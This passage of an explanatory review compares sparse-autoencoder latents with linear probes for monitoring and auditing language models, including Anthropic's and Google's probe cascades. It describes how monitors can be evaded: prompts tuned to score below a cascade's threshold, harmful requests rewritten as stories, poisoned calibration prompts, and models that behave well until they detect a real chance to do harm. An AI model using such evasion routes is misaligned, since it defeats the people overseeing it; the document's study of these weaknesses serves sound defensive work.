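The largest advantage for latents in a direct comparison comes from a student project at ETH Zürich, *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026). Reward models score a chatbot's answers during training, and a paraphrase can make them prefer the worse answer. The researchers trained small neural networks to detect such paraphrases. On Anthropic's dataset of harmless and harmful replies, the networks were 92–95% accurate with latents and 51–56% accurate with raw activations.

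The SAEs had been trained on that same dataset, which may have helped. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test for false answers, latents still did better for all four reward models, but by 11 to 17 percentage points instead of 38 to 44. As in the bioweapons study, an SAE seems to help more when its training data resemble the task.

Some of the benefit may come from using few inputs, which doesn't require an SAE. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a prompt requires an external tool. With 900 training prompts, a probe on 151 neuron-level inputs had an AUROC of 0.934, compared with 0.880 for a dense probe on 94,720 inputs. The dense probe scored 0.9998 on its training data, so it had overfitted. Smith and colleagues had hoped that sparse probes would have this advantage on harmful requests.

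Another 2026 system, *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), monitored replies as a model wrote them, using a weighted sum of about 32 latents. Its average F1 score was 90.8 on prompts and 84.3 on replies, compared with 84.4 and 77.0 for the best rival systems that also work during writing. This shows that latents can work well, but not that they beat raw activations, because the rivals were trained safety models and the comparison did not include a simple linear probe trained on the same examples.

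### New formats and languages

Latents did best in the Anthropic and Goodfire studies when the test data differed in format from the training data. Other studies found the opposite:

| Study | Change from training to test data | Better input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bricken and colleagues | Translation and encoding | Latents |
| Goodfire | Synthetic to real messages | Latents |
| Tillman and Mossing | English to other languages | Raw activations |
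| Tillman and Mossing | Single messages to conversations | Similar |
| Smith and colleagues | New sources and jailbreaks | Raw activations |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Translations and other changes | Often raw activations |

One possible explanation is how well the training data for the SAE and the probe covered the new kind of text. Anthropic added biology data to its SAE's training, and Goodfire trained both its SAE and its probes on data that included Japanese. For the language test, OpenAI trained its probes only on English. But Smith and colleagues found no clear benefit from adding their probe's prompts to an SAE's training data, so coverage can't be the whole explanation.

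Transfer can also depend on the language. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a classifier that flags a text as toxic if any of a few chosen latents fires on any token. It reached an F1 score above 0.90 in English. The latents chosen in English also worked well in Russian and French, but less well in Arabic and Chinese, and least well in Amharic. An auditor would therefore need to test an SAE probe on each language that matters, just as with a dense probe.

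### Reasons a person can check

An SAE probe may be worth using even if it is slightly less accurate, because a person can inspect the reasons for its decisions. With the *Qwen-Scope* classifier, a reviewer can trace each alarm to a latent and the token on which it fired. A dense probe can also show which tokens scored highest, but the reviewer has to guess what pattern it found in them.

*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), by two researchers at the British bank Barclays, describes probes that use SAE latents to predict, before each action an AI agent takes, whether the agent needs a tool and how risky the action is. Probes on raw activations predicted better, but the researchers kept the SAE because bank staff need evidence for audits and for tracing the causes of failures. They also set the most important latents to zero to check whether the probe's prediction depended on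 them. This tests the reasons for the probe's decision, not the reasons for the agent's.

Simpler classifiers can make the reasons even easier to follow. The Anthropic team built a decision tree based on whether each of three latents had fired, one of which responded to mentions of dangerous pathogens. A biosecurity expert could check every path through such a tree by hand. But even the team's deeper trees were less accurate than logistic regression, so the expert would have to decide how many extra mistakes to accept for a clearer rule.

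An auditor can't reliably avoid this trade-off by using a dense probe to make decisions and latents to explain them, because the latents may explain very little of what the probe does with raw activations. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, removing the 50 most important latents changed 32.7% of a probe's predictions when the probe was applied to the SAE's reconstruction, but only 2.1% when it was applied to the raw activations.

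## Probes in use at Anthropic and Google

A company that monitors a chat model has to check every exchange for as long as the model is in use, and nearly all exchanges are harmless. In the earlier example, with 100 harmful requests in a million, the company pays for 10,000 checks per harmful request. The choice of monitor therefore depends largely on running cost, and Anthropic and Google have both adopted probes.

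### Why a probe is nearly free

Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, were separate language models trained on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what its Claude models may help with. The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

A separate classifier takes so much compute because it processes the whole text again with its own billions of weights. A probe reuses activations the model already computes to write its reply, so the only extra work is a weighted sum of them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times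 as many.

### As good as a classifier 2% of the model's size

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy Anthropic would lose by using a probe. They trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which asked for help with biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 disguised questions, some disguised in ways that were not in the training data. Another 2,500 came from red-teamers, people who try to break a model's safeguards, and had drawn harmful replies from a Claude model.

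For comparison, the Anthropic team trained separate classifiers of several sizes, which used between 0.6% and 25% as much compute as the main model. The team measured performance with a version of AUROC that counts only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%.

The best linear probes performed between the 2% classifier and the 9% classifier. One of them kept a moving average, computing each new value as half the current token's score plus half the previous average. Its result was the highest value the average reached. A probe that averaged the activations did worse than even the 0.6% classifier.

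Another good probe used prompted probing, the method Tillman and Mossing tested, with a question about bioweapons added to the prompt. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes a version that adds only 29 tokens and consistently improved detection of malicious prompts on benchmarks that weren't used to train the probe.

Retraining only the main model's last layer as a classifier did about as well as the 25% classifier. Anthropic keeps its models' architecture secret, so the exact amount of compute this option needs is unknown. For illustration, the team used 4.25% of the main model's compute for the retrained layer and 0.1% for a probe.

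The team also tried using a probe to decide which prompts a full-sized classifier should check. This cut the cost of running that classifier to less than a tenth without a significant loss of performance. But the red-teamers had been attacking other classifiers, so the test could not measure how well a probe would work against people trying to fool it.

### How Constitutional Classifiers++ works

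Anthropic's next system had to address both the cost and two new kinds of attack. Some attackers scattered a harmful question through a harmless-looking code file and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". The old system checked prompts and replies separately, so it could miss a reply that was harmful only in the context of the prompt.

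Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which checks the reply together with the prompt. This made attacks harder but took 50% more compute. They then had a small classifier check everything and pass on about 10% of traffic to a larger one. In the final version, a probe does the screening:

1. A linear probe scores each token from the activations of all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model is processing the exchange. A moving average smooths the scores.
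2. If the smoothed score crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, which Anthropic made by fine-tuning its smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. About 5.5% of traffic gets this far.
3. The system combines the two scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

For instance, if the probe's score is 3 and the classifier's is −5, the combined score is 1.65 − 2.25 = −0.6. Assuming a final threshold of zero, the exchange continues even though the probe flagged it as suspicious.

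The probe's score is still useful in the last step because the probe and the Haiku classifier tend to make different mistakes. In tests on about 7,000 stored attacks, combining them worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than combining two separate classifiers, whose scores were more alike.

A probe that scores unfinished text is trained on labels that each cover a whole exchange. Harmful exchanges often begin harmlessly, so ordinary training would push the probe to give high scores from the beginning. The Anthropic researchers instead weighted each position's error by e to the power of its smoothed score. If half the positions in a harmful exchange score −3 and the other half score 2, the low-scoring half gets only 0.7% of the total weight, so the probe can keep its scores low during the harmless opening. In a harmless exchange, the same rule gives the most weight to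 any positions that wrongly score high.

### What Anthropic's figures compare

The table shows the four systems Anthropic tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Compute (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
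| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of any system in the table. The system with two separate classifiers in sequence already used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, mostly because of a newer model and better engineering. The remaining reduction of about eight times is a better measure of what the probe contributed.

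The extra compute fell from 23.7% to about 1% of the compute used to run the protected model. Anthropic calculated the 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, a large model. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to the compute used by a smaller model.

Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate during a month of "shadow deployment" in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 87% drop that Anthropic describes is relative to the 0.38% reported for the original classifiers in 2025. Compared with the older system in the table, the drop is only about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused less often than the final one. The probe therefore saved much compute but led to slightly more refusals. The researchers also found that the probe raised more false alarms than the separate classifiers on harmless scientific requests.

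Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, with rewards of up to $35,000. In about 198,000 attempts they found one high-risk vulnerability, and no attack got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but weaker evidence that it is harder to break than its predecessors. The older system had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. If both systems were equally robust and attempts were independent, a result at least this favourable to the new system would occur about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed four of the eight questions and the reward rules between the two tests.

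Anthropic has since started using probe classifiers to monitor Claude Mythos Preview for cyber misuse, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of part of the model's system card.

### Google's problem with long prompts

Kramár and colleagues studied cyber misuse on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens. A mean-pooled linear probe missed nearly all attacks hidden in long prompts. Taking the peak of a moving average caught them but raised many false alarms.

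An attention probe also missed 87.88% of the long attacks, because the many harmless tokens in a long prompt can together outweigh a harmful one. Suppose, for illustration, that one harmful token has an attention score of 8 and every other token has a score of 0. Attention weights are proportional to e to the power of the score, so the harmful token gets about 2,981 times as much weight as any other token. It gets 75% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 0.3% in a prompt of 900,000.

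Maximum pooling avoids this because adding harmless tokens cannot lower the highest score. But each extra token is another chance for a false peak, and some maximum-pooled probes flagged more than 40% of long harmless prompts. For most of their experiments, Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise: a probe that computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts.

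Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked but was 22 times as expensive. The selected probe needed only 3,175 short prompts and conversations for training.

| Error | Mean-pooled linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
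| Missed short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed long attacks | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed attacks built up over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, close to the 2.04% of Gemini 2.5 Flash with a monitoring prompt, and cost less than 1/10,000 as much to run. The error bars are wide, so the ranking of the best methods is uncertain. The probe isn't linear, since it passes each activation through a small neural network before the attention step. Google's results therefore support cheap classifiers on raw activations, but not linear probes specifically.

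The findings informed Google's use of misuse probes in the versions of Gemini that it offers to the public.

### A cascade with two thresholds

A cascade decides most cases with a classifier that takes little compute and the rest with one that takes more. In Google's version, the probe passes a prompt if its score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. A language model classifies the prompts that score in between. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, a high probe score always leads to another check.

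Here is an invented example with a million prompts a day, 100 of them harmful:

| Decision by the probe | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | 969,890 | 5 |
| Ask the language model | 30,000 | 40 |
| Flag | 10 | 55 |

Suppose the language model flags 1% of the harmless prompts it receives and 90% of the harmful ones. It then adds 300 false alarms and 36 correct ones, for totals of 310 false alarms and 91 attacks caught. If the language model checked all the traffic itself, flagging 0.3% of harmless prompts and 90% of harmful ones, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms and catch 90 attacks.

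The cascade does better here because the probe clears most of the harmless prompts that the language model would have flagged by mistake. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues saw a similar effect and also attributed it to the two classifiers making different mistakes.

If a probe check costs 1/10,000 as much as a language model check, the million probe checks cost as much as 100 language model checks. The cascade also makes 30,040 language model checks, so it costs about 3% as much as checking every prompt with the language model. A cheaper probe would save almost nothing, but halving the number of uncertain prompts would nearly halve the total cost.

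Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly 1/50 of the cost. They report that the cascade made the fewest errors when it sent 8% of prompts to Flash, though an appendix gives about 3% for the same setting. Sending 8% of prompts of average length would cost 1/12 as much as sending every prompt, so the 1/50 figure probably refers to a cheaper setting or to shorter prompts.

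### Attacks and repeated checks

In the example, the language model never checks the five harmful prompts that the probe lets through. An attacker who learns to write prompts that score below the lower threshold can therefore avoid the stronger classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned of this weakness in 2025. Anthropic later red-teamed a complete system of this kind, but Google's tests used mostly fixed or automatically generated attacks.

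For the story attacks in Google's table, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as a story. An attack counted as successful only if the monitor missed it and the reply was still as harmful as one from a Gemini model without safety training. After the team used AlphaEvolve, an automated search system, to improve the instructions for writing these attacks, 26% succeeded on a single try. If tries were independent, about 95% of attackers would succeed within ten. The real figure is probably lower because some requests are harder to disguise. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence.

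Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm, which matters for AI agents that take many steps. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, ten checks give a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% chance of at least one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors on an agent that had received malicious instructions from a tool, and counted alarms over ten attempts at each task. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms, one probe caught none of 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt, despite an AUROC of 0.922. Other monitors, with thresholds set for 10%, raised false alarms in 18.7% to 20.0% of cases.

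### The missing comparison with SAEs

Neither company tested an SAE in these systems. The systems' success shows that classifiers on raw activations can perform well enough, with little enough compute, to run on real traffic, but it doesn't show that SAE probes would have done worse. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues cited the bioweapons study and the comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues as evidence that linear probes are hard to beat. Those earlier results may explain why Anthropic chose probes, but citing them adds no new evidence against SAEs.

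SAEs require too much compute for some uses. A full SAE encoder at one layer of Gemma 2 9B adds the 5% calculated earlier, several times the 1% that Anthropic's whole system adds. A probe on 20 chosen latents would need far less compute, so compute alone doesn't exclude it. However, Anthropic's probe worked best when it used all the layers, and doing the same with SAEs would require one for each layer.

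A direct test would replace the probe in one of these cascades with an SAE probe and count the missed attacks at the same refusal rate and compute. It would still provide little evidence about how well either method discovers unexpected harms, because both companies decided beforehand which harms to look for.

### When the model changes

Companies often replace their models and could save work by keeping the same probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was a chat model, and the other was a reasoning model made by training the base model on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

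The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors. The probes' AUROC still changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on prompts like the training data, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on an independent set. Rotation in directions other than the probe's own doesn't affect its score.

The probes ranked prompts about as well as before, but their alarms were already unreliable on the base models. At the default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, depending on the base model, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. With the model unchanged, a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in the training collection caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts from another source.

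Shire and Kim (2026) tested more directly the effect of changing the model in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model and ran the same kind of prompts again. In 18 comparisons covering 16 public updates, the false alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At a million harmless prompts a day, that would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

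AUROC can't detect this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. If harmless scores follow a bell curve and an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the order stays the same, but the share of harmless prompts above the old threshold rises from 1% to about 15%.

Developers may also need to transfer a probe to a model of a different size. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe transferred from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one had an AUROC of 0.948 on exam questions, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained directly on the larger model. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one gave results close to chance.

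Resetting a probe's threshold after a model update is much easier than retraining the probe. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and set the threshold so that 1% of them would raise an alarm. This restored the intended false-alarm rate in all nine comparisons from the first part of their study, without new labels.

The stored prompts then become a target for attackers. Shire and Kim replaced ten of 1,000 stored prompts with harmful ones that the probe scored very high. Those ten filled the top 1% of scores, so the new threshold was among the highest harmful scores, and the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. A company that reuses a probe therefore has to protect the stored prompts from tampering and should test the new threshold on known attacks.

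## The argument that only unsupervised methods find the unexpected

Anthropic and Google could rely on probes because they had decided in advance which harms to monitor. The auditor in the opening example also has to find out whether anything else is wrong with the model. The argument that probes can't do this has four steps:

1. An auditor needs labelled examples to train a probe.
2. People can label examples only for a concept they have already named.
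3. Before an audit, nobody has named some of the dangers.
4. An auditor who uses only probes will therefore miss those dangers.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar reason for preferring SAEs to linear probing, which has to start from a hypothesis. Supporters of SAEs usually add a fifth step to the argument, that an SAE learns its concepts without labels and so can find ones nobody has named. That step needs its own evidence, because a method that uses no labels can still miss the danger.

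### Testing the steps

Step 1 is true, but a probe can reveal a problem that its label doesn't name. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe to detect chatbot writing and found that it responded mostly to punctuation. This only works for problems connected to the label, so a probe for break-in requests would not reveal that a model flatters its users.

A single label can also cover many dangers. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks gives the example of a model that may have cheated on a coding task. The auditor can apply a lie detector to the model's statement that the code contains no cheating, without knowing what the cheat is. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* makes a similar case for lie detection, provided that the alignment tests are otherwise comprehensive. The auditor still has to ask about the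 right subject, and the model has to know that its answer is false. A lie detector won't catch a bias that the model can't report, because the model isn't lying. The deception probes described earlier also transferred poorly between kinds of lie, so no dependable broad probe exists yet.

Step 3 is plausible, although "unnamed" can mean either a familiar harm in an unexpected place or a danger that fits no existing category. Peng and colleagues describe a study that used SAEs on data about which chatbot replies people prefer and found that toxic replies won surprisingly often. Toxicity was already a familiar harm, so an auditor with ready-made probes for several hundred such harms could have run them all on the same data with very little compute. A danger that fits no existing category is a stronger case for unsupervised methods, but probably a rarer one.

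Step 4 follows from the others, but few auditors would use only probes. Behavioural tests can also reveal problems that auditors haven't named, as Google DeepMind's model-diffing agent did when it found differences that nobody had asked about. A later section covers AuditBench, which compares such black-box tools with white-box ones. Marks also argues that interpretability is unlikely to beat ordinary machine learning at fixing a problem that is easy to trigger and recognise in a model's outputs.

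Behavioural tests are weakest against a model that behaves well until it detects, with high confidence, a real opportunity to do harm. This model answers every prompt the auditor can write just as a harmless one would. Its activations may still differ, for instance because it is computing whether it is in a test. This is the best reason to search a model's activations for dangers the auditor hasn't named, but it doesn't show which tool to use.

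Clustering is an unsupervised alternative to SAEs. Marks and colleagues grouped the next-token predictions of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, partly by how each prediction would change the model's weights in training. They hadn't specified any behaviours, but many of the groups made sense to a human reader. In one, the model continued numbered sequences, and in another it predicted "to" before a verb. These behaviours are harmless, and the researchers say that evaluating such groups is an open problem.

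### Whether the dictionary contains the danger

Step 5 holds only if the SAE has a latent that represents the danger. The missing London boroughs and the synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues suggest it may well lack one, especially if the danger is rare.

One remedy is to train an SAE for a particular subject. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that the extra latents in such specialised SAEs accounted for some of what a general SAE had left as error. However, the auditor has to choose the subject first. That is easier than naming the danger, since a subject as broad as chemistry is enough to start with, but it still requires some idea of what to look for, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

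A sparse autoencoder may also split a concept across several latents. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* explains that models represent some concepts as curved shapes, and that a single direction gives only a partial view of a curve. Each latent may then cover only one section of the curve, and an auditor who reads the latents one at a time could find nothing alarming. Goodfire is working on a method to find such groups automatically.

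Even a latent that accurately represents a behavior doesn't help the auditor if it never fires during the audit. The auditor can run an SAE only on the activations they collect. If a model misbehaves only after a secret phrase, and no transcript contains that phrase, the relevant latents may stay at zero.

### The case for discovery

Peng and colleagues make the fullest case for SAEs as discovery tools. They distinguish between known and unknown concepts to explain why SAEs did badly at detection, steering and unlearning but well in studies meant to discover concepts.

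Their main example is a study by Movva and colleagues of what makes people engage with news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on text embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole text. They selected the latents that best predicted engagement and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from methods without an SAE, such as prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful.

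The other main example comes from research by Lindsey and colleagues on how models produce their answers. After a model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line, which ended in "rabbit". The researchers intervened on the model's internals and confirmed that it had planned the rhyme. It would have been hard to guess this mechanism and train a probe for it.

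Peng and colleagues give two reasons why SAEs suit discovery. First, an SAE reduces an unmanageable number of possible concepts to a list that a researcher can search, and its latents are often precise. A latent for animals in general, for example, would not have shown that the model was planning to write "rabbit". Second, errors matter less in discovery than in detection, where they can mean missed cases. If a latent for protests misses some headlines about protests, the researcher can label all the headlines directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE.

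The point about errors is right for latents that exist, since labelling can expose a bad one. But labelling can't reveal a concept that has no latent, which is the kind of miss an auditor worries about.

The headline study was also easier than an open-ended audit because it had an outcome to predict. Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer, even if the concept is an ordinary one, such as surprise. An auditor who asks whether anything else is wrong has no engagement figures to rank the latents by, but can compare two models instead. One study that Peng and colleagues cite used SAEs to compare two sizes of OLMo2 and found that the larger one was better at reproducing archaic spellings in historical texts.

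They also based their distinction on other researchers' published results and did not test SAEs and rival methods on known and unknown versions of the same task. They acknowledge that the distinction isn't strict and cite some newer successes with known concepts.

### McGrath, Nanda and Marks

In a 2025 exchange that Marks copied into the comments on Google DeepMind's announcement, Tom McGrath of Goodfire described unsupervised learning as "the only way to actually learn something new". McGrath wrote that the announcement was confusing, perhaps because people disagreed about what interpretability is for. McGrath preferred the term "interpreter models", reasoning that the goal matters more than the details of the method.

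Nanda replied that the original hopes for SAEs had been much more ambitious than finding unknown problems. People had also wanted SAEs to represent each concept cleanly and, ideally, to break activations down completely. Nanda wrote that finding unknown problems was still promising but was a weaker claim on its own, and that the team had tested the other claims.

Marks denied that the team had tested SAEs. Marks argued that even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly into concepts people understand, a sparse probe on its latents might not transfer much better than a dense probe. Marks thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. Marks was glad the team had checked this idea, which could have been true, but thought its failure was evidence against interpretability in general rather than against SAEs.

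This objection holds for the sparse probes, but not for the dense probes on SAE reconstructions, which also did worse on new kinds of prompts. A complete decomposition would have preserved all the information the probes needed.

Nanda answered with the longer list of failures given earlier and added that most good applications of SAEs were in discovery. Nanda leaned towards making discovery the field's central focus, but saw good arguments on both sides.

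Marks then suggested that when a simple method matches an SAE, sometimes the SAE was less impressive than it had seemed, and sometimes the task never needed interpretability. For example, plain semantic search of the training data did well in an auditing experiment at Anthropic. Marks took this mainly as a sign that training data are easier to understand than people had realised. Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind replied that SAEs were still doing poorly for the amount of work the field had put into them.

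A commenter compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which give a useful first impression but can leave things out or draw boundaries in odd places. The commenter expected a supervised method to work better once a researcher has a hypothesis, and doubted that SAEs suggest better hypotheses than black-box methods, which don't require expensive training.

Marks was happy to treat SAEs as a fancy form of clustering with some connection to the model's mechanisms. Many others had hoped for "enumerative safety", an exhaustive and accurate account of a model's computation, and Marks agreed they had good reason to be disappointed. Marks estimated that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from finding problems nobody anticipated. This is a personal guess about interpretability as a whole, but if it is roughly right, even a sound version of the unknown-problems argument accounts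 for only about a third of the case for interpretability.

### Known problems without usable data

Marks expects most of the value to come from cases where people can name the problem but can't collect data that isolate it. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* gives the example of a classifier meant to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays. All the X-rays with pneumonia come from hospital A and all the others from hospital B, so the classifier learns to recognise the hospital instead. Everyone may know this, but better data could require moving sick patients between hospitals.

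Marks and colleagues built a text version of this problem from professional biographies. In their training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. A linear classifier trained on Pythia-70M's activations therefore learned mostly gender. The researchers corrected it with a method they call SHIFT:

1. They found the 67 latents that contributed most to the classifier's accuracy on the training data.
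2. A person read the texts on which each latent fired and judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession.
3. They set those 55 latents to zero and, in a further step, retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table's last column gives the lowest accuracy among these four groups.

| Classifier on Pythia-70M | Accuracy | Lowest group |
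| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Irrelevant latents removed | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Latents removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Gendered words deleted, no SAE | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any gender labels. An ordinary probe for gender would have been hard to train on the data SHIFT used, because gender and profession were perfectly correlated in it.

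The row on deleted words comes from *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a later post that questions whether the task needed an SAE. Pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" were removed from the biographies, and an ordinary probe was trained on the remaining text. The probe did as well as SHIFT at layer 1 but reached only 86.5% at layer 4, the layer used in the original study. Someone without balanced test data might not have known which layer to choose. Even so, the result shows that a few obvious words accounted for most of the bias.

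Marks accepted that the task was easier than expected and became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. Marks still thinks the general argument holds, because almost no other technique can even be applied to the problem. SHIFT also has one advantage over deleting words, because a person reading the latents can notice a bias that nobody suspected, while someone deleting words has to know which ones to delete.

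Later tests have not settled the matter. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates SHIFT and adds a dataset of Amazon reviews. One version uses a probe trained on the unwanted signal to choose the latents, which requires the labels that SHIFT was meant to do without. The post on deleted words calls follow-up results promising, but says none are known to separate concepts important for safety, such as whether a reply is correct or merely pleases the user.

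SHIFT may fail on the problems that matter most. In *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers*, Marks imagines one classifier that detects whether a statement is true and another that detects whether smart people would think it true. A person can easily recognise a latent for female pronouns, but latents for "true" and "true according to smart humans" might fire on all the same texts that people can check, so someone inspecting them couldn't tell which to remove.

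Another commenter on Google DeepMind's post doubted that the problem would come up often if people put as much effort into creating data as they would into interpretability. That is a reasonable default assumption for the X-rays, where money could solve the problem. It is less convincing for the two kinds of truth, because more examples don't help if nobody can label them correctly.

### From a latent to a probe

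An auditor doesn't have to choose between the two tools. Since SAEs are more promising for discovery and probes for detection, an auditor can use them in sequence:

1. Run the model's transcripts through an SAE and look for latents that are unexpectedly active.
2. Read the texts on which they fire, write down what the concept seems to be, and test that description on new texts.
3. Collect and label examples of the concept.
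4. Train a probe on the raw activations and use it for detection.

*Discover-then-Name* (2024) describes a similar, earlier procedure for CLIP, a model that links images and text. It uses an SAE to find concepts in CLIP's activations, names them from a vocabulary, and gives the named concepts to a classifier. That classifier still depends on the SAE, whereas Peng and colleagues recommend labelling the data for the concept directly, after which the SAE is no longer needed.

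This fits the evidence on both tools, but each step can go wrong. The SAE may have no latent for the danger, or so many active latents that the auditor misses the important one. Suppose an auditor tests 131,072 latents for a difference between two sets of transcripts, and each latent with no real difference has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. If none really differ, about 131 will still pass by chance. Retesting those on new transcripts, at the same standard, would leave at least one false lead only about one time in eight.

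The check in step 2 should also include the model's behaviour. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals has to rest at least partly on what the model does. A latent labelled "plans to deceive" is weak evidence by itself, but much stronger evidence if it also predicts when the model will mislead a user.

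In step 3, the auditor can accidentally train the probe to repeat the latent's misses. Suppose 1,000 texts contain the concept and the latent fires on 700 of them. If the auditor uses the latent to assign the labels, the other 300 count as negative examples, and training pushes the probe to miss them too. People or a language model should therefore label the texts from the written description, including texts on which the latent didn't fire. The finished probe needs the same out-of-distribution tests as any other.

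### What a probe reads and what drives the answer

A probe can detect a concept accurately from information that has little effect on the model's behaviour. SAEs may help check for this after the probe is trained. *Decodability is Not Causality*, from September 2026, tests this idea on a probe for true and false statements in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The researchers instructed the model to answer deceptively and ranked 16,384 SAE latents twice, once by how closely each latent's direction matched the probe's weights and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to a small change in the latent.

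Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings. About 0.6 would be expected by chance (100 × 100 / 16,384), so the rankings are related, but most of the latents that best matched the probe were not among those to which the answer was most sensitive. When the researchers removed 16 latents that ranked high on both lists, 13% of the answers changed, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random latents changed 1%.

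Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18% of the answers, so the direction did affect the model's behaviour. Choosing latents by how closely they matched the probe's weights worked badly because it ignored how strongly they fired. A selection that accounted for firing strength changed 17.6% of the answers with just 16 latents. A probe can therefore help find the causes of a behaviour if the auditor also looks at the activations.

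These changes did not make the model honest. In one test on 800 statements, 86 answers switched from "True" to "False" and 4 switched the other way, while factual accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The latents influenced which answer the model gave, but the experiment doesn't show that they are a mechanism for deception. It also mainly covers one model, one layer and one SAE. An auditor could use the same check to learn whether a probe's alarm is related to the model's behaviour, but only for the part of the probe's signal that the SAE reconstructs.

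## What sparse autoencoders found in audits of real models

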